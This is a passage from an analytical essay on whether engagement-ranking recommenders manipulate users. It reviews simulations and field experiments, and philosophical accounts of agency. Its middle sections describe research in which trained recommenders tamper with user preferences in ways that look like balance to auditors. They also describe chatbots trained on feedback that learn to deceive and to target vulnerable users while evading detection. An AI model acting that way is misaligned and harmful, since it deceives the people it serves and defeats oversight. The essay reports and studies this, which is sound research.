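Selection had this effect even when it took place after every round, which is surprising because cooperation then had no longer period over which to pay off. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that cooperation when selection happens, looks like a good learner and gets copied. They also found that Q-learning, the method used by Calvano's simulated sellers, could fail without an outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Engineers therefore can't assume that setting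 the discount factor to zero will make a system myopic.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Showing an article to a type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The researchers ran the site twenty times with population-based training, using twenty recommenders scored on how accurately they predicted clicks, and twenty times without it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

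The researchers put the shifts into this environment themselves, as they point out, so the experiment only tests whether selection makes the shifts larger. At accuracies above 60%, the selected recommenders changed users more than ordinary ones of the same accuracy did, but at low accuracies they changed users less. As a remedy, the researchers tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This largely worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

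It is unclear how far this carries over to A/B testing. Krueger and colleagues saw the strongest effects with many versions and frequent selection, whereas a company usually compares a few versions at a time, over weeks. But a large platform may run tests for years, and each new version starts from the previous winners.

### Systems that plan ahead

Reinforcement learners can plan without an outer loop. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram of the recommendation problem and found a path from each recommendation to the user's hidden opinions, and from those opinions to later rewards. Where such a path exists and the system can raise its reward by using it, they call user tampering "learnable". To determine whether a particular system has learned it, they propose comparing that system with the one the same training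 would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system is exploiting user tampering.

This test is useful but slightly too broad. In the two-round example, a myopic system that happens to show an extreme item will then show another, which it would not have learned to do if the first had no effect. It therefore meets the definition without aiming to change anyone. A planner differs because it chooses the first extreme item even though a moderate one would have got more clicks in that round.

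Their simulation produced many choices of that kind. A recommender made thirty recommendations to each of five users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. When the recommender showed users an article from the side they opposed, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

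They trained a Q-learning system on these users and then observed it over 10,000 runs with each one. With left-wing users, it tended to show centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the run, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to users who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't follow this pattern with the centrist, because nothing it showed would change that user. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not used in training.

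By a rough calculation, this could increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user seven right-wing articles loses about 2.1 clicks, because each has a 10% chance of a click when a left-wing article would have had 40%. If those articles pushed the user to the limit, fifteen left-wing articles afterwards would gain up to 5.3 clicks.

The tampering looks like balance, so an outside auditor who saw a left-wing user receiving a series of right-wing articles might well conclude that the system was reducing filter bubbles.

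Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a much simpler recommender, which made random recommendations for the first third of the run and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It received about as much reward as the trained system. They find this more concerning, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a safer strategy would have received about as much reward. But it also suggests that tampering added little reward. The comparison doesn't clearly support either reading, because about three of the ten random recommendations come from the opposing side and also polarise the user.

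*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, came closer to his own version, in which predictable users bring in more clicks. Each simulated user's preferences were represented as a direction, like a compass bearing, and all the users started at around 130°. Users chose less randomly if their preferences lay near 80°, and much less randomly near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users in those areas. Preferences also moved over time towards whatever users expected the recommender to offer.

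The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over the whole sequence. They also scored the recommended items against users' initial preferences and against what they called "natural" preferences, the ones users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last column below shows a reinforcement learner that the researchers also rewarded for scoring well on both of these measures.

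| Average total per user | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learning recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and drove users into one small region of the preference space. Judged by the users' initial preferences, its recommendations had no value. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though much less. The penalty worked, but it reduced the reinforcement learning recommender's engagement by about 30%, to slightly below that of the myopic one.

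Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. The same is true of the other simulations. They all assume that recommendations change people, and they show that a standard learning method will often find this change and use it. The simulated users never talk to one another, join a party or vote, so it takes a further argument to show that changing individuals would damage society.

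### Chatbots that learn from approval

A language model has many more ways to raise a score than a recommender does, because it writes its own output instead of choosing among things that people have already made. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings that real users give. The chatbots reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the chatbots learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

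Targeting of this kind is hard to spot. If a chatbot manipulates one user in fifty and an auditor reads one conversation from each of fifty random users, the auditor has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no manipulation. Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and using another model to filter out bad responses during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

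In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) had language models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and trained them on what won the audience over. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the models had been instructed to be truthful. The near-tripling may have started from a low base, and the audiences were also language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

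These experiments mostly show harm from neglect, since the reward left out honesty and the models learned that dishonesty could raise it. A false reassurance can earn an immediate thumbs-up, before the user discovers it was false and without changing what the user wants. So making a system myopic, which removes much of the incentive to shift users' preferences, would do little to prevent this kind of harm.

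### Doubts about Russell's mechanism

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff, 2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that any existing system was doing it. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain would be too small to detect amid noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. He also thought that Russell's examples might involve information rather than preferences. If a system introduces someone to a new YouTube channel and they watch the rest of its videos, they may have found something they always would have enjoyed. Ozzie Gooen replied that the two are hard to separate, and asked whether a disagreement about abortion would be one of information or of preferences.

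The two-round example makes changing a user look easy, since a single item doubles the chance of a click. Suppose instead that each extreme item raises the chance of clicking on the next one by 0.00001, starting from 0.4, while moderate items stay at 0.5. A system that showed only extreme items would start with 20% fewer clicks, and its total would not catch up until about 20,000 recommendations. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day would take about two months to get through that many. A company that ran a two-week A/B test would see that the extreme version got clearly fewer clicks and would drop it. These numbers are invented, but they show that Russell's mechanism depends on how quickly people change, how many clicks the system loses early on, and how far ahead the system plans or how long the test runs.

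A commenter on Freitas-Groff's question proposed a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximiser shows it to them, and this may make them more extreme in a self-reinforcing cycle. That would be neglect combined with feedback. To test which explanation is right, the commenter suggested offering the algorithm an item that gets fewer clicks but polarises the people who click on it. A system that merely follows clicks would not recommend it.

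The simpler explanation leaves less for Russell's mechanism to explain. If extreme items already get more clicks than moderate ones, an algorithm will show them whether or not they change anyone's preferences. The incentive to shift preferences makes a clear difference only where extreme items get fewer clicks at first, and there the system has to accept fewer clicks until its users' preferences have changed. The second premise holds in either case, because a ranking formula that ignores a serious harm can hurt people badly even if their preferences never change.

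Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of the wider case against recommenders. His newsletter summary of *Human Compatible* had restated Russell's mechanism, and he did not list it among his disagreements with the book. But after going through the widely read arguments that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles, he found them unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems seemed to him to predate recommender systems. He mentions an interview with the campaigner Tristan Harris in which the host pointed out that WhatsApp has had terrible effects without a recommender, and Harris agreed as though this supported Harris's case.

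One reader replied to Shah that social media companies have an obvious incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learners that keep people on their platforms. Shah answered that this was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude that it was probably true. He thinks an armchair theory about billions of different people is "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts", and that even medium-quality data should outweigh it. That seems to undervalue the simulations a little, since they at least show that ordinary learning methods can find the strategy. But he is right that an incentive doesn't prove the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little data or capacity, or because other strategies raise the score more.

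### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Russell's mechanism is more plausible on platforms whose recommenders plan ahead, as some do. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but that optimising long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. In 2018 Facebook described Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform, and it at least experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Another commenter on Freitas-Groff's question pointed out that Facebook's paper gives too little detail about the experiments to show whether a system without planning would have done just as well.

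The length of time over which a system adds up its rewards matters more than whether it is called reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a reinforcement learner in production at YouTube that counted rewards over four to ten hours. That is long enough to favour a video that leads to an evening of viewing, but seems too short to reward a slow change in somebody's politics. The Chinese video app Kuaishou has gone further. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) reports that the company fully launched a system trained to shorten the time before users come back. Anything that makes people return more often, including a change in what they want, could raise the system's score.

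Companies choose what to publish about their recommender systems, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead most of today's systems plan. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Field experiments on real platforms mostly address the easier question of whether a different ranking changes people at all, for whatever reason.

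## Whether engagement ranking has harmed societies

The third premise is that recommender systems have caused serious social harm. Supporting it requires showing that ranking by predicted engagement changed what people saw, that what they saw changed them, and that these changes added up to societal harm. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. People may see more angry posts without becoming angrier, or they may become slightly angrier without this affecting any election or harming any minority.

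Each link needs a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of shoppers who go to Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended winter hat. Analysts who counted such clicks had credited recommendations with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity, but some of those shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, some people who reach an extremist video through a YouTube recommendation might have watched it without the recommendation.

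Researchers usually compare a ranked social media feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. The chronological feed isn't neutral, since it favours whoever posts most often. When researchers report that ranking "amplifies" something, they usually mean only that users see more of it than they would in a chronological feed.

### What ranking shows people

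Some of the best evidence on exposure comes from Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

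The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers about the chronological tweets varied. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an average tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 SD.

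To test whether people simply like angry tweets, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, if they wanted to see more like it. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking was therefore raising engagement partly with political tweets that users said they would rather not see.

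The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted. It was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed.

This is good evidence that engagement ranking changed what people saw on one platform at one time. It's much weaker evidence about lasting changes in people, because participants reported their reactions immediately after each tweet. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

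A later audit of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between what people value and what the ranking promotes. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label posts for nineteen basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts X was more likely to promote from those accounts expressed values slightly opposed to their own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

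Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts because they replied. X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This explanation fits the data, but they haven't tested it causally. They recorded only 961 labelled engagements, from 149 people, and replies are rare.

Evidence from YouTube suggests the opposite. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots, programs that watched videos automatically, to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. Four bots first watched the same videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched what the person had watched next. The other three instead followed simple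 rules, such as always taking the top "up next" video or picking one at random from the homepage.

On YouTube, the rule-following bots watched less partisan material on average than the real people did, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. If the recommendations were pulling people towards extremes, the bots should have watched more. When a heavy consumer of partisan videos switched to moderate ones, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference after about thirty videos. So the partisan viewing seems to have come mainly from people's own choices.

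Hosseinmardi's bots ran after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, partly in response to complaints about rabbit holes, so the result does not establish what the earlier recommender did. A bot also can't be persuaded by a video and go looking for more. The Twitter and YouTube findings are compatible, since a ranked feed can contain angrier posts than a chronological one and still be milder than what the most partisan users seek out.

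### Switching the ranking off in 2020

The largest experiments on attitudes took place during the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta worked with outside academics to test changes to Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to keep the normal ranking or switch to a chronological feed for three months.

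*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The normal ranking had therefore been showing people less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed would have, though more incivility on Facebook.

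Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' affective polarisation (dislike of people in the other party) or on their other main measures of political attitudes. In a companion experiment with 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the wider project's results exposed the limits of changing news feeds to depolarise people.

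Researchers later disputed what the experiment had compared. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation and incitement. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had cut the share of untrustworthy news in the normal feed by about a quarter during the experiment. If so, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might differ outside a polarised election campaign.

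The objection is strongest against the finding that ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, because the emergency measures might account for it. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes, which it could explain only if ordinary ranking polarised people in a way that the cautious version did not, and nobody has shown this. However, the participants had already been using ranked feeds for years, so any effect on them could have occurred long before the researchers switched the ranking off.

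### Changing feeds on X

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run such an experiment and rarely get it. Two teams experimented on X without the company's help.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

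In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In a separate experiment, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

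Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility among Americans. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they used X, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiment.

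These effects are small, and the confidence intervals come close to zero. Still, attitudes shifted in opposite directions in two parallel experiments, as expected if the posts caused the change, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The comparison with three years of rising hostility only gives a sense of scale. The researchers measured attitudes the day after the study ended, so they could not tell whether the effect would last, and a second week might not have increased it.

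The experiment also doesn't test engagement ranking itself. Both groups used X's normal ranking, and the researchers altered its output by their own rule. Their finding applies to engagement ranking only if such ranking promotes hostile posts. In their data, political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking might therefore increase hostility mostly by showing people more politics. The audit by Milli and colleagues supports a stronger link, because it found that ranked tweets were more hostile than chronological ones.

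*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

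| Share of participants who… | Used to chronological: stayed → switched to ranked | Used to ranked: stayed → switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| used X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% | 80.5% → 78.9% |
| thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | 41.0% → 40.2% |
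| followed a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. When the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events, switching the ranking on made people more conservative by 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed.

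Changes in whom people followed may explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. X's ranked feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed, and fewer than half as many from news outlets. People who were new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and by the end their *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who turns the ranking off will still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect in 2020.

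Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that also make them react differently to a change. Gauthier and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. The estimated effects of switching the ranking on are also based on only about 1,200 people.

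This is the strongest evidence so far that a deployed ranking algorithm changed people's political views. It doesn't show that the algorithm polarised them, because switching it on had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. It is also unclear whether the change was harmful, since a Democrat and a Republican could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the country was worse off.

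The experiment also doesn't show why the ranking favoured conservative posts. They might simply have attracted more engagement, and earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking favoured the political right well before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences. If somebody at X had adjusted the ranking to help conservatives, the shift would result from a plan and would not support the full claim.

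### The dispute over adolescents

Much of the public argument about social media concerns teenagers' mental health, but little of the evidence isolates the effect of ranking. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He points to the timing, and to the correlation between heavy use and depression, which is stronger among girls. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level, though some uses might harm some young people. Reviewing Haidt's book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that studies mostly find small effects or none, and that young people who are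 already struggling may use these platforms more. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is one of the better studies supporting Haidt, but it gives little support to the case against ranking algorithms, because the rollout took place mostly before Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. The researchers suggest that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their classmates.

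### Similar problems without engagement ranking

Something other than ranking might also cause political divisions online. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a simple platform with 500 users. Each was a language model playing a person whose age, income, religion and politics came from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the program picked users at random, and they could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Nothing in the simulation learned what would keep users engaged.

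The users soon separated by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (follows across groups − follows within groups) ÷ all follows

The index runs from −1, when everyone follows only their own side, to 1, when everyone follows only the other side. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Attention was also unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

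Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Half of each user's ten-post timeline came from people they did not follow, and the simulation favoured posts that already had many reposts, which is a crude form of engagement ranking.

A better test is their chronological version, which showed the newest of these posts instead. The most-followed user then had 56 followers on average, down from 203, and attention became much more equal, so most of the inequality in this simulation depended on the ranking. But users separated by party as much as they had with the ranking, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

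The study tested five other changes. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference, because users kept engaging with their own side. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence and raised the E–I index to −0.74. However, about 87% of follows were still within a group, and attention became more concentrated.

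How far these simulations apply to real platforms depends on whether language models behave enough like people. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind and found that researchers had not done enough to check them against reality. They argued that language models could make the problem worse, because it is hard to see why a model acts as it does. For example, a simulated user told to be a Republican may follow other Republicans because the model has learned a stereotype.

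Other critics have found that the results vary with the set-up. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which simulated people drift towards an "average persona" and respond to small changes in wording. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which networks of language models moved towards consensus unless the researchers gave them a bias towards confirming their own views. In another study it describes, thousands of models polarised unprompted. The tendency to agree may come from the training that makes chatbots pleasant to deal with. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that models trained in this way often reach consensus where real platforms are full of conflict. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and got the same broad patterns, but the position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness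 Audits* (2026) calls for more systematic checks.

Some evidence also supports the method. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, tested ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with verified news. Adding more news to their feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable experiment with people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging for predicting short-term clicks, but those are much easier to simulate accurately than years of political conflict.

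Like Schelling's model of segregation, Larooij and Törnberg's simulation shows a possible cause. Sharing and following can divide people by party without an engagement formula, but the simulation can't show that they did so on Facebook. Ranking could still add to the division. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that ranking added hostility on Twitter, because it compared the ranked feed with tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow.

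### From individuals to societies

No experiment has tested the last link, from changes in individuals to damage to a society. Trials like those on Facebook and X are badly suited to testing it, because they give different feeds to people who live in the same society and read posts from the same politicians and newspapers.

Ranking may change what those politicians and newspapers write. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, and found that users shared posts about political opponents about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Anyone who wants a large audience therefore has a reason to write more about opponents. If politicians do this, their attacks will appear in chronological feeds too, and a trial that compares ranked and chronological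 feeds will miss most of the effect.

Suppose that before a platform introduced engagement ranking, 30% of politicians' posts were attacks. Politicians notice that attacks reach more people, and after a few years 60% of their posts are attacks. The ranking also favours attacks, so they make up 70% of the political posts in a ranked feed. A trial comparing ranked and unranked feeds would find a difference of ten percentage points, but the full effect of introducing the ranking would be forty points.

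People in a trial also influence each other. If a ranked feed makes someone angrier and they complain to a friend with the chronological feed, the friend may become angrier too, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Changes in whom people follow may take years to build up, as new users join and existing ones alter their networks.

Averages can hide harm as well. The false rumour in the earlier example led to 500 threats, but only one reader in 100,000 threatened anyone. A trial with 23,000 participants would probably include no one who made a threat, and even if it included one, the group's average attitude would barely change.

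These are good reasons not to treat the trials as proof that ranking is harmless, but they aren't evidence of harm, because the effects that trials miss could go in either direction. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranking showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. If that was typical, ranking would have reduced the audience for fabricated news over the years and made publishing it less profitable, and the trial would have missed that benefit. Someone who thinks ranking has damaged politics through its effects on publishers still needs to show that publishers changed what they wrote, that ranking was the reason, and that the change harmed the public.

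Such evidence might come from comparing whole countries or regions that adopted a ranking system at different times, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. So far the comparisons between countries are crude. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024) covers twelve rich democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States, where the increase began long before ranked feeds existed, and it fell in about half of the countries, although people in all of them use much the same platforms. Ranking is therefore unlikely to drive polarisation everywhere, or to have been its original cause in America. The study is much weaker evidence about a country such as Myanmar, where millions of people came online for the first time within a few years and many of them used the internet only through Facebook.

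## What makes a system an agent

If Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence in Myanmar, it may have done so only as an icy road contributes to a crash, without being an agent. The fourth premise requires the system to be an agent of the harm. Whether any recommender can be one depends on what "agent" means, and philosophers and computer scientists have defined the term in very different ways.

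Philosophers usually define an agent as something that can act intentionally (*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, 2026). Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to explain simpler kinds of agency. Computer scientists tend to require much less. In 1995, the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, applied the term to anything we can describe as using sensors to detect what is around it and effectors to do something in response, which includes a smoke alarm. Five other accounts are meant to avoid both extremes.

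### Five accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe his "intentional stance" as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. The stance is useless for a lectern, because anyone who knows how heavy the lectern is can already predict that it will stay where it is, without supposing that it wants to.

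In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose three criteria for agency. An agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Under these criteria, an agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. A user who sees only her own feed finds that it responds to her clicks, changes overnight even if she does nothing, and after a few months reacts differently to the same click. At that level, the recommender is an agent. An engineer who can see the code and the data could describe the same software as a fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and at that level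 it is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the three criteria leave out goals. A river arguably meets all three, since it rises in response to rain, keeps eroding its banks when the rain stops, and responds differently to the next storm once it has cut a new channel.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets a stricter standard, modelled on the living cell. An agent must define its own boundary, actively drive its exchanges with its surroundings, and regulate this activity by its own norms. A cell builds the membrane that separates it from the water outside, pumps ions across that membrane, and dies if the ion balance goes badly wrong.

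The definition doesn't restrict agency to living things, but machines can't easily meet the condition that an agent must set its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Engineers likewise decide which pieces of software make up "the recommender". If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end.

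It is similarly hard to show that a machine acts on norms of its own. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca considers a self-driving car whose software reroutes it to a petrol station when the tank runs low. The software is preserving the car rather than itself, and does so because programmers designed it to, so the behaviour only looks like self-preservation.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment. On this approach, a *minimal agent* is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on its objective. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is a minimal agent because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

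Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right:

chance of cheese = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

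Going left gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If a researcher now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left.

A further check shows that the mouse is responding to the consequences of its choice. If the researcher puts the mouse in a random square whichever way it turns, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. A similar check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that reaching the right-hand square was only a means of getting cheese.

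The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask in *Group Agency* (2011) whether an organised group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, has other states that specify how things should be, and acts to make things that way. One of their examples is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

They argue that a group can meet these conditions without just adding up its members' opinions. Suppose a company's policy is to launch a new ranking formula if it raises engagement and is safe, and three managers vote.

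| | Does it raise engagement? | Is it safe? | Should we launch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote separately on engagement and safety and the company then applies its policy, it will launch the formula even though two of them think it shouldn't. The launch follows from the company's procedure, and one cannot predict it from what most of the managers want.

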